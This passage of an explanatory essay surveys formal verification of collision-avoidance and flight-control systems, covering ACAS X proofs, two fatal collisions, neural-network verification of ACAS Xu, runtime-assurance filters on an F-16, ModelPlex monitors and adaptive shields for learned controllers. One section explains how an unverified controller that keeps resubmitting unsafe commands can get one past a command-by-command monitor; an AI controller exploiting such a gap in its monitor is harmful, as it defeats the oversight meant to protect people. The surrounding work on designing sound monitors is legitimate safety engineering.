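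This does not justify the risk in the original advice. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that aircraft climbing or descending fast may be more likely to level off than to continue, but the ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was changing the system to address it.

### Proofs against an intruder that manoeuvres

A natural response is to let the intruder choose its own manoeuvres. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game between the pilot and the intruder. The pilot wins if the aircraft never come too close, and a proof has to give the pilot a strategy that wins against every choice the intruder can make. Two real pilots may choose conflicting manoeuvres even when both want to avoid a collision.

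In the main version of the game, the intruder can change its vertical acceleration as often as it likes, up to a limit c. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the pilot's winning strategy is to assume the worst. If the original advice called for an acceleration of a, the pilot uses a + c, so the aircraft still accelerates relative to the intruder at a rate of at least a. The safe region from the earlier proof then applies unchanged, provided heights and climb rates are measured relative to the intruder.

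The limit c is unavoidable, because no strategy can guarantee escape from an intruder that can out-manoeuvre the pilot's aircraft, but it is also fairly strict. The theorem for correctable advice requires the pilot's maximum acceleration under an advisory to exceed a + 2c. The usual values are g/2 for that maximum and g/4 for a, so c must be less than g/8. The theorem therefore does not cover an intruder following its own advisory at the standard g/4. Users can choose other values, but a larger c means assuming a more agile aircraft and a pilot prepared to use that agility.

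The game proofs also give a weaker guarantee about the pilot. The 2016 theorem shows that every pilot who complies with the advice is safe, while the game version shows only that at least one way of complying is safe, and the pilot has to find it. Suppose that in the encounter above, ACAS X advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet a minute. The intruder is descending at 1,500, so a pilot climbing at 1,500 has a relative climb rate of 3,000. If the intruder levels off, the winning strategy keeps that relative rate, so the pilot has to climb at 3,000 feet a minute, which is more than ACAS X's strongest climb advisory requires. A pilot who stays at 1,500 is still obeying the advice, but comes within 40 feet of the intruder's height while the two are no more than 500 feet apart horizontally.

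A separate theorem covers an intruder that varies the closing speed, for instance by turning, but not one that turns round and gives chase. Cleaveland and colleagues leave combining horizontal manoeuvres with correctable advice to future work. They also assume that pilots respond immediately, and they do not repeat the comparison with the score table.

### Überlingen, 2002

On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, which told the airliner's crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The airliner's crew followed an air traffic controller, who had told them to descend. The ACAS X proofs do not apply to this accident because the aircraft carried TCAS, but the accident tests the same assumptions.

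Cleaveland and colleagues describe the Überlingen collision as a failure of TCAS, while Jeannin and colleagues attribute it to conflicting advice from TCAS and air traffic control. The second description fits better, because the two TCAS advisories were compatible and would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. John Lygeros and Nancy Lynch analysed TCAS formally in 1997. According to Jeannin and colleagues, Lygeros and Lynch assumed that one aircraft would end up with advice to climb and the other with advice to descend, and proved a minimum vertical separation by hand. That assumption was true at Überlingen, but the aircraft collided because the crews did not both follow the advice.

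The assumption that the pilot complies was false for the airliner. The cargo crew did comply, but for their aircraft the assumption that the intruder keeps a constant vertical rate was false. The game theorems allow for an intruder that descends at the same time, but the cargo crew would have had to descend faster than the intruder, and a crew cannot tell from an instruction to descend that the other aircraft is descending too.

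A proof could have made it explicit that safety depended on pilots following the advice, but only rules and training could get them to follow it. In its guidance, the FAA now tells crews to respond immediately to this kind of advice, even if it conflicts with instructions from air traffic control, according to a 2026 presentation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents.

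### Washington, 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet carried TCAS II, the version of TCAS that airlines use, not ACAS X. The helicopter had no integrated traffic-alerting system, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, and was flying above the published altitude for its route.

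TCAS II issues traffic advisories, which alert the crew to another aircraft, and resolution advisories, which tell them to climb or descend. Wagner (2026) reported in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's final board meeting, that the jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but never received a resolution advisory. TCAS II does not issue resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. FAA guidance forbids pilots to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. Wagner concludes that TCAS worked as its designers intended. They had chosen the altitude limits as a compromise to reduce nuisance alerts.

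ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, currently has the same altitude limits. The safe-region theorems concern the advice a pilot receives, but the comparison covered only the score table, without the adjustments that ACAS X makes near the ground. Even if the table contained safe advice for an encounter like this one, the crew would not hear it. The model also does not include the ground, although a low aircraft has little room to descend.

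A fuller proof would have exposed the problem. Jeannin and colleagues count silence as safe only if ACAS X can still issue safe advice a second later. It cannot do so below the altitude limit, so aircraft on converging paths there would immediately produce counterexamples. But the designers already knew that TCAS would be silent there because they had designed it that way. The question was whether fewer nuisance alerts justified the loss of protection at an airport where helicopters crossed the path of landing jets. This is a validation question, and answering it requires data on traffic and false alarms.

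The NTSB looked for such data in simulations. With ACAS Xa on the jet, the traffic advisory would have come eight seconds earlier. Lowering the limit for resolution advisories to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90%. With the jet's equipment unchanged, a development version of ACAS Xr, the variant for helicopters, reduced the risk by more than half. These results come from simulations of the accident's circumstances, and Wagner doesn't say how many more nuisance alerts a 300-foot limit would cause.

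The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) blames the collision on failures of airspace design, safety oversight and risk management at the FAA and the Army, as well as on equipment. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Collision* (2026) counts 50 recommendations to the FAA, the Army and others, while AVweb gives a total of 33. According to Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, the top recommendation is for equipment that receives the position broadcasts of nearby aircraft. Aircraft must already transmit these broadcasts in most controlled airspace, but the FAA does not require them to carry a receiver, and the jet had none. Wagner's presentation also proposed recommendations to the FAA on adopting ACAS Xa's improved alerts, lowering its altitude limits and using ACAS Xr in helicopters.

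In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues expected ACAS X to be in service around 2020. By January 2026 the FAA had approved the standards for ACAS Xa, while ACAS Xr was still in development.

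## Neural networks for drone collision avoidance that passed their listed properties

The ACAS X researchers could check a table of scores state by state. For ACAS Xu, the drone version, engineers explored replacing the table with neural networks, which cannot be checked this way because they have no list of states. In 2017 researchers proved several properties of a set of prototype networks. In 2022 two other researchers showed that networks from the same prototype could steer a drone into a near mid-air collision.

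### From a table to networks

The part of ACAS Xu in question advises a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". The full score table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned it out where neighbouring scores were similar, which left 120 million states with five scores each, or just over 2 gigabytes.

That is still too much for certified aircraft computers, according to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen's *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). Modern hardware could hold the table, but certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, and a replacement for the table would have to be under about 120 megabytes to fit on older hardware. They trained a network to reproduce the table's scores, with extra penalties for errors that could change which advisory ranked best. The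 network gave the same advice in 90 to 94% of the states where the table advised a turn. In simulations it did better than the table on most measures, which they attribute to the network smoothing over the jumps between the table's grid points.

A later version uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together they hold about 600,000 numbers, compared with the table's 600 million, and take up less than 3 megabytes.

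### How a network verifier works

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that checks whether any input in a given region produces a given output. To prove a property, the user has the program search for an input that violates it. If none exists, the property holds throughout the region. Otherwise, the program returns the violating input as a counterexample.

The method relies on the network's units being simple. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once the program fixes which units are "on" (positive) and which are "off", the network reduces to linear equations, which the standard simplex algorithm solves quickly.

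For example, take a network with one input x between −1 and 1. One hidden unit receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. Checking two cases is enough to prove that the result never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many inputs. If the first unit is on, x is positive, so the second unit is off and the result is x, which is at most 1. If the first unit is off, the result is −x, which is also at most 1.

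Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units that can be on or off, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, tries to repair the inconsistency, and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off, only after five attempts on the same unit. Each split also narrows the range of other units, as in the example, where fixing the first unit determined the second. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units determined whether the rest were on or off.

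### What the properties state

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on a single network and some on most of the 45. Three of them are, in plain words:

- **Property 3:** if the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and flying towards the drone, and both aircraft are fast, the network does not report "clear of conflict".
- **Property 5:** if the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.
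- **Property 6:** if the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away, well off the drone's nose and flying the opposite way, the network reports "clear of conflict".

These three properties held, but not all ten did. Six held in every network tested, and a seventh held in 41 of 45 before the program ran out of time on the rest. The test of another property timed out altogether. A further test found an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. The last property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow, failed in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so in effect they rejected the property.

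None of the ten properties states that the aircraft never collide. Property 3 allows a turn in either direction, and for aircraft at the same height it applies too late to help. The speeds in its definition add up to at least 1,940 feet per second, so the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other in under 0.7 seconds. In that time the strongest turn moves the drone about 12 feet sideways. Property 5 applies only when the aircraft are already closer than 500 feet. Both are still reasonable checks, since a network that failed them would be giving absurd advice.

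In Jackson's terms, the properties belong to the specification, because they mention only the network's inputs and outputs. The requirement concerns the aircraft, and deriving it takes premises about how aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left that derivation to future work and suggested combining Reluplex with the safe regions from the ACAS X proofs.

### Checking a network against safe regions

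Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, checked individual decisions in a simplified system of their own that gives climb and descent advisories. They used the weaker "safeable" condition, which allows a later advisory to correct an earlier one. If the network always gives a safeable advisory when one exists, an intruder that starts in the safeable region never causes a near collision, so checking individual decisions can support a claim about a whole encounter.

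Reluplex accepts only straight boundaries, but these regions have curved ones, so the researchers replaced each curve with line segments that could enlarge the unsafe region but not shrink it. They then cut the result into slices, which gave 42,032 queries. Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 of them, or 9.4%. In about two-thirds of the counterexamples, the network output "clear of conflict" when it should have advised a manoeuvre.

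Some of these were real faults in which the network gave no warning of an imminent collision. Others came from a requirement that no trained network could meet. In places, the states where climbing is unsafe and those where descending is unsafe meet at a single point, and no other advice is safe nearby. The network would have to switch between advising a climb and advising a descent at exactly that point. The researchers proposed checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which would remove these cases but leave the most delicate states unchecked.

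### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the prototype networks together with the aircraft. They made assumptions that favour the networks: the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the drone follows every advisory instantly and exactly, and the sensors are perfect.

They worked backwards from collisions. They divided all the near-collision states into about 1.27 million small sets. For each set, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and ran the networks there to see whether they would have given the advice that led to the collision. They discarded the history if the networks would not have, and otherwise went back another second. The search ends when no history remains, or when it reaches an initial state, meaning the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (about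 18.5 km) apart, beyond the system's range. To keep the number of network runs finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. They then replayed each collision the search found on the original networks without rounding.

The first collisions usually appeared in less than a minute. The paper describes four in detail:

| Drone's speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | What happened |
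|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The drone turned right as soon as the intruder came into range, but still came within 309 feet of it |
| 114 | 1,100 | The drone was clear of the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into that path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The drone kept turning right until the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart |
| 111 | 390 | The advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision |

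Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might have prevented the first collision, but the drone had about 50 seconds to react. Based on the speeds and angles they recorded, a strong left turn through 90 degrees, followed by straight flight, would have kept it more than 4,000 feet from the intruder's path. The second case is worse because the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if the drone had flown straight. In the third, the aircraft were less than two feet inside the limit for a near collision.

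Three of the four intruders fly at about 650 knots or more, faster than airliners normally cruise. The designers trained the networks for speeds this high, but such speeds would be rare in service. The fourth flies at an ordinary 231 knots. Bak and Tran trace that collision to how the networks receive the intruder's direction, as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When the intruder passes directly behind the drone, the number jumps from one extreme to the other although the aircraft have hardly moved.

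The paper does not report testing the original table, so it does not show whether the table shares these faults. The jump in the angle probably does more harm in a network, which has to learn that −180 and 180 degrees mean the same direction, than in a table, which can store identical scores for both. That reason for suspecting the compression does not apply to the other collisions, and the network had mostly outperformed the table in the 2018 simulations.

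Random testing would have found some of these faults. Bak and Tran simulated encounters between aircraft at the same height and found an average of about 17 near collisions per 1.5 million encounters. When the height difference was closing, they found only about one per 21 million. They found none of the cases with a fast drone.

The same method produced a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, roughly the speed of sound. The proof applies to the version with rounded inputs, and it checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks.

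A network can also fail tests of single decisions and still avoid collisions. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues examined prototype networks for smaller drones. In some places a slight change in the input changed the advice, which is normally a warning sign, but their closed-loop analysis found no collisions under certain assumptions about how the aircraft move. Their networks receive the intruder's position as distances ahead and to the side, which avoids the jump in the angle.

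### The properties as a benchmark

A defender of the 2017 work could reply that the properties were only a benchmark for comparing tools, which is largely fair. Katz and colleagues did not claim to have proved collision avoidance. Reluplex answered all eight of a set of simpler test questions, while the best rival program answered three. That comparison is equally valid whether or not the properties matter to a pilot.

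But Katz and colleagues also gave certification as a reason for the work, calling it "paramount" to prove that a set of inputs cannot produce an erroneous alert. They concluded that their success showed promise for verifying real-world networks, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites the ACAS Xu results in support of this. The results show that a program can check difficult properties of a network this size, but they are poor evidence that the network is safe, because Bak and Tran found collisions that contradict none of the proofs.

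### Proofs over real numbers, programs that round

Reluplex's theory assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. A network that adds 100,000,000 to an input of 1 and then subtracts it should output 1, but the program outputs 0. If the advice depends on whether that output exceeds 0.5, a correct proof about the network describes different advice from what the program gives. Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, so rounding matters mainly where two advisories have almost equal scores.

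The verifier also rounds its calculations. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee a sound result. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but there is no similarly quick way to check a finding that no counterexample exists.

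Bak and Tran cite *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, a 2020 paper by Zombori and colleagues, as evidence that rounding can make verifiers unsound. Bak and Tran's method runs the actual network on each rounded input, so its results include the network's rounding errors, provided the aircraft's computer rounds the same way.

### Repairing controllers that fail

Recent work also tries to fix controllers that fail. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) deals with learned controllers that divide all possible states into a finite number of cells and assign one action to each. The program computes the set of states reachable from the initial states. If that set includes an unsafe state, the program looks for a different action that avoids it, going back one step at a time because the decisive mistake may have come much earlier.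 It then changes the actions only in the affected cells and verifies the controller again. It either returns a controller with a proof or reports that it could not find one.

In a cruise-control task, Kresse and colleagues' method repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never hit the car in front. The proof assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so it does not cover one that brakes. In a steering task, the original controller showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs but failed verification until the method changed 39 of its cells. The researchers cannot tell whether those cells could have caused rare unsafe behaviour or the computed set of reachable states was too large. All of their tasks involve only a few physical quantities, and they name larger systems as the most important remaining challenge.

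Controllers that work from camera images are harder to verify because a small movement can change every pixel. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) split the image into separate objects and calculate how each one shifts or rotates as the system moves. They use the resulting limits on every pixel to compute a set that contains every state the system could reach. They tested the method on three standard exercises: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging a single arm, and swinging two linked arms. The guarantee covers only the objects and movements in the model of the scene, so it would not cover a bird flying past the camera.

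## An F-16 with a safety filter that overrides the pilot or autopilot

Engineers who prove a property of a neural network have to redo the proof whenever they retrain it. Runtime assurance avoids this. An unverified controller or a human pilot flies the aircraft while a monitor checks its state. If the aircraft is about to become unsafe, the monitor switches control to a fallback, a simpler manoeuvre or controller that engineers have verified separately.

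*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software while it runs. The safety argument depends on the monitor and the fallback, so engineers can replace the main controller without a new proof.

Wan and colleagues show that this fails if the monitor judges commands one at a time and the controller can keep submitting new ones. Suppose the monitor wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands, and its errors are independent. A controller that submits ten unsafe commands has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one accepted. With 50 commands, the chance is 92%. To prevent this, the monitor has to compute a set of commands that very probably contains no unsafe ones, and accept only commands from that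 set.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function defines such a set. It is a function h of the system's state that is at least 0 when the state is safe and negative when it is not. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state at least one available command satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If h starts at or above 0 and the controller always picks a command that meets this condition, h stays at or above 0.

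Suppose an aircraft must stay above a certain altitude. Let h be its height above that floor in feet, and let α(h) be 0.1h feet per second. At 1,000 feet above the floor the aircraft may sink at up to 100 feet per second, at 100 feet it may sink at up to 10, and at the floor it may not sink at all. A pilot who starts at 1,000 feet and always descends at the maximum permitted rate is 368 feet above the floor after 10 seconds and 50 feet above it after 30. A safety filter that enforces this limit changes the pilot's command as little as possible. At 1,000 feet, it would leave a descent of 60 feet per second alone and reduce one of 150 to 100.

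The condition also applies outside the safe set. If a gust pushes the aircraft 50 feet below the floor, h is −50 and the aircraft must climb at 5 feet per second or more. A lasting disturbance is harder to handle. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a somewhat larger set than the original. Suppose a steady downdraught, not included in the filter's model, adds 10 feet per second to the sink rate. A pilot who keeps pushing down can then end up as much as 100 feet below the floor, where the required climb of 10 feet per second only cancels the downdraught. If the engineers know that downdraughts will be no stronger than this, they could set the floor 100 feet higher.

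The example assumes the pilot can change the sink rate instantly, but real aircraft take time to level off. If an aircraft sinking at 200 feet per second can accelerate upwards at 1 g, or 32 feet per second squared, it needs 200²/(2 × 32) = 625 feet to level off. If it is only 50 feet above the floor when it starts, it will cross the floor. The filter must therefore keep the aircraft within a smaller set of states, from which it can still avoid crossing the floor.

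### The filter on the VISTA

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out new flight-control software. An AI pilot can fly the VISTA, but a human pilot gave the commands in these tests.

Guardrails has a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. At each moment it simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state, finds the smallest safety margin along the way, and checks that the aircraft would complete the turn. The result is a margin, m, which is at least 0 if the backup would keep the aircraft within its limits.

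Many barrier-function filters solve a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the pilot's. Guardrails blends two commands instead, which takes less computation:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises to 1 as the margin falls to 0. For example, suppose the pilot asks to roll towards a forbidden area at 20 degrees a second, while the backup would roll away from it at 10. At λ = 0.5 the aircraft rolls towards the area at 5 degrees a second. At λ = 0.8 it rolls away at 4. At λ = 1 the backup has full control, and the simulation has already shown that it stays within the limits from there. The safety proof depends on this fact, so the flown filter does not need to check the condition on dh/dt.

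The team made five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2024, with 14 test scenarios. As far as Singletary and colleagues know, nobody had previously flown a barrier-function method on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. The pilots deliberately tried to break the limits:

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor (the g-force on the pilot) of 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4 g | The filter's command stayed within the limits, but the aircraft overshot them by fractions of a g |
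| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed within the limits, with mild bouncing near them |
| Geofence, an invisible boundary in the airspace | Flew straight at the fence, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The filter turned the aircraft parallel to the fence and held it there |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load factor together | Made repeated attempts over ten minutes | The aircraft respected the fence and the floor but slightly overshot the load limits |

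Singletary and colleagues report that the filter succeeded in all 14 tests. This is encouraging, especially because the pilots were trying to cause failures, but 14 tests are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate. A filter with a 10% chance of failing each test would still pass all 14 nearly a quarter of the time. The report also comes from the filter's developers, and Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety technology.

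### What the guarantee assumed

The load-factor overshoots occurred even though the filter's guarantee held in the model. In the model, the load factor moves towards the commanded value at a rate proportional to the remaining gap, so it never passes that value. The filter therefore only capped the command at 4 g, which was enough to keep the modelled load within that limit. The real actuators respond in a more complicated way, and the measured load went past 4 g. Singletary and colleagues suggest a lower cap or a better actuator model.

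A fraction of a g did no harm here, but the model makes other simplifications. It treats the aircraft as a point and assumes that its nose always points in the direction of travel. It leaves out wind and does not describe how airspeed changes. In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and none of the limits used would have stopped it from becoming dangerously slow. Singletary and colleagues propose preventing these rapid losses of speed with additional limits on the aircraft's pitch and angle of attack.

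Wind matters most when the aircraft is close to a fence. Suppose it flies at 600 feet per second and starts a turn with 60 degrees of bank at the last moment that would work in still air. It takes about 17 seconds to turn parallel to the fence, and during that time a wind of 50 feet per second (about 30 knots) towards the fence carries it more than 800 feet too far. The filter would detect the drift as it updated the margin, but it would already be flying the full backup turn and would have no stronger maneuver available.

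Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that their safety assurances depend on the model. They argue that simplified models have worked well for filters on drones and legged robots, and that the theory behind those results could also provide practical assurances for the F-16. It could do so only if there is a limit on how much the real jet's behavior differs from the simplified model's. The theorems also assume that the aircraft's position and motion are known exactly.

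F-16s carry an older form of runtime assurance, an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground. Singletary and colleagues call such collisions the leading cause of F-16 fatalities. Hard manoeuvres can make pilots disoriented or unconscious, so a warning may not be enough. The system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It takes over completely, which makes sense if the pilot may be unconscious, while Guardrails usually leaves the pilot some control. The ground-collision system also levels the wings as part of its manoeuvre, while Guardrails' backup turn assumes that the aircraft is already upright, with less than 90 degrees of bank.

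### A monitor derived from the proof

Guardrails uses a model to check whether the aircraft can still escape. ModelPlex, a method that Mitsch and Platzer illustrated with a water tank, also checks whether the real system behaves like the model.

Mitsch and Platzer use the theorem prover to derive the monitor, because an alarm that sounds when the level passes 100 litres would come after the tank has overflowed. Monitoring the proof's invariant would be no better, because for the tank the invariant is the same condition. The original proof shows that every run of the model is safe. For the monitor, the prover works on a different claim, that at least one run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the present one. It cannot prove this in advance, because the real tank might do something else. It simplifies the claim as far as possible, and the conditions that remain unproved become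 the monitor.

Let L be the previous level, L′ the present one, f the commanded flow and t the time between the measurements. With a drain that can remove up to 1 litre a second, the monitor for the 100-litre tank is:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (100 − L)/10

L′ = L + f × t

0 ≤ t ≤ 10, L ≥ 0 and L′ ≥ 0

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts in a safe state and every pair of consecutive measurements meets these conditions, the present level is safe. A computer can check the conditions quickly because they involve only arithmetic on measured values. To allow for rounding, the monitor works with a lower and an upper bound for each number, so rounding errors can cause a false alarm but cannot hide a violation. Engineers still have to translate the formula correctly into executable code.

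The first condition can also run on its own to check the controller's command before the valve moves. In a simulation, Mitsch and Platzer gave the tank a controller that commanded too high an inflow. This check rejected the command, and the fallback drained some of the water. Later they added an unexpected inflow for two seconds, equal to a tenth of the tank. The check on commands could not detect this because the command was acceptable. The full monitor detected it at the next measurement, while the tank still had enough room for the fallback to prevent an overflow.

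### Detecting the hose in time

The result is different if the hose from the first section is filling a nearly full tank. The tank holds 90 litres at one check, and by the next the hose has delivered 12 more instead of the expected 10. The monitor correctly detects that the model is wrong, but only after two litres have spilled onto the floor.

ModelPlex therefore has a third check, the prediction monitor. Before a command reaches the valve, the monitor tests whether any disturbance up to an assumed size could make the system unsafe before the next check. With disturbances assumed to be at most 0.2 litres a second, it rejects any inflow above 0.8 litres a second at 90 litres, the same maximum as in the proof that included the hose.

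The guarantee then depends on the assumed limit. If the hose actually delivers 0.5 litres a second, an inflow of 0.8 litres a second brings the tank to 103 litres. Mitsch and Platzer say that without a limit on the deviation, a fallback can only do its best from the moment of detection. That may still be enough if the tank has room to spare. Suppose the same hose starts when the tank holds 50 litres and the inflow is 1 litre a second. At the next check the monitor expects 60 litres and measures 65. The fallback closes the valve and opens the drain, which removes water twice as fast as the hose adds it.

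Measurements never match a model exactly, so a monitor has to tolerate small differences or it will keep triggering the fallback. But if it tolerates a difference of 1 litre per check, it will never detect a hose that adds 0.1 litres a second, and a command meant to fill the tank to exactly 100 litres will fill it to 101. The engineers have to include this tolerance in the margin as well.

### What the monitor cannot see

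A monitor depends on its sensors. Suppose a faulty float shows 90 litres whether the tank holds 90 or 92. A command to add 1 litre a second for 10 seconds is safe at 90 litres but causes an overflow at 92. The monitor receives the same reading in both cases, so if it approves the command 95% of the time at 90 litres, it also approves it 95% of the time at 92.

Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take two situations and a command that is safe in one but not in the other. Let r be the monitor's risk of approving an unsafe command in the unsafe situation, and b the chance that it blocks the safe command in the safe one. Let d measure how well the available information distinguishes the two situations, from 0 if it is identical in both to 1 if it always tells them apart. Then:

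r + b + d ≥ 1

With the faulty float, d is 0, so r and b add up to at least 1. Adding a second sensor that detects the fault nine times out of ten and never gives a false alarm raises d to 0.9, so r and b could add up to as little as 0.1. For example, a monitor that approves the command whenever the second sensor reports no fault never wrongly blocks it and, when there is a fault, wrongly approves it 10% of the time.

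The theorem applies to every possible monitor, so better software cannot avoid it, but the theorem does not rule out safe operation. The designers may be able to show that the faulty situation cannot arise. Otherwise, the monitor can approve only commands that are safe in both situations, such as an inflow of 0.8 litres a second, which is safe from both 90 and 92 litres. If no such command exists, the monitor has to use the fallback. Limiting the commands or using the fallback makes the tank fill more slowly or stop filling, even when the float is working.

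### Fallbacks that fail or start too late

The proof that the fallback is safe has its own assumptions. Opening the tank's drain works only if the drain is clear. Stopping, a common fallback for driverless cars, is safe only if the car stops somewhere safe. In Wan and colleagues' analysis, the limit on the overall risk is the sum of the monitor's risks at each decision plus the risk that the argument for the fallback is wrong. With a risk of one in a million per decision and ten decisions a second, the limit for an hour's flight is 3.6%, even if the fallback is perfect. Wan and colleagues show that engineers can avoid this accumulation by bounding the risk of a wrong state estimate over the whole flight at once, then choosing the permitted commands by a fixed calculation that adds no risk.

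A good fallback can also start too late. The aircraft that was sinking at 200 feet per second needed 625 feet to level off. If the monitor and actuators take another second to respond, it needs 825 feet. Guardrails addresses this by simulating its backup before it is needed, but the simulation's accuracy depends on the model's. Starting earlier gives more protection against model errors but causes more unnecessary interventions. In the altitude tests, Guardrails began to intervene relatively far from the floor, which Singletary and colleagues list as a limitation because it takes control from the pilot sooner than necessary. A stronger response close to the floor would also have reduced the bouncing, but they chose to leave the pilot more authority.

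### Repairing a false assumption during operation

After an assumption fails, the system may have to keep running in conditions that its original proof does not cover. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that rewrites the specification while the system is running, and applies it to controllers that learn by trial and error. A program called a shield checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any that would violate the specification.

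The specification is in GR(1), a restricted form of logic for describing behaviour over time. It requires the system to meet certain guarantees if the environment meets certain assumptions. The restriction makes it practical to build a shield from the specification automatically.

One of the two test environments is a simulated mine with a water pump. The pump must run after the water gets high, and it must be off after methane appears, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both guarantees, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

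The repair works as follows:

1. A checker compares events with the assumptions and pauses the controller if one is false.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
3. A second program checks whether any controller could still meet all the guarantees under the weaker assumptions.
4. If none could, the second program produces a strategy by which the environment would defeat every controller. The learning program uses this to weaken the guarantees as well.
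5. The system builds a new shield and continues.

In the mine, the repaired guarantee is that the pump must run after high water unless there is methane. Georgescu and colleagues trained controllers under the original assumption and then tested them in conditions that violated it. Rewards in this environment are negative, so a number closer to zero is better:

| Controller in the mine | Average reward | Success rate |
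|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller from the original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learned controller with a fixed shield for both guarantees | −747 | 0% |
| Learned controller with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

The other environment is Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. The specification assumes that oxygen falls by one unit per step under water, but in the test it began to fall twice as fast below a certain level. The fixed shield built from the original specification failed in every run. The adaptive shield succeeded in every run by giving up some of the goals for reaching divers, and it averaged a score of 59. A shield built in advance from the correct oxygen rule also succeeded in every run and scored 76, but scores varied enough between runs that the difference may be due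 to chance.

"Success" here means meeting the repaired guarantees, which can be weaker than the original ones. In the mine, water can keep rising as long as there is methane. The researchers also wanted high water to clear eventually, so they had to add the assumption that methane repeatedly goes away for long enough to pump.

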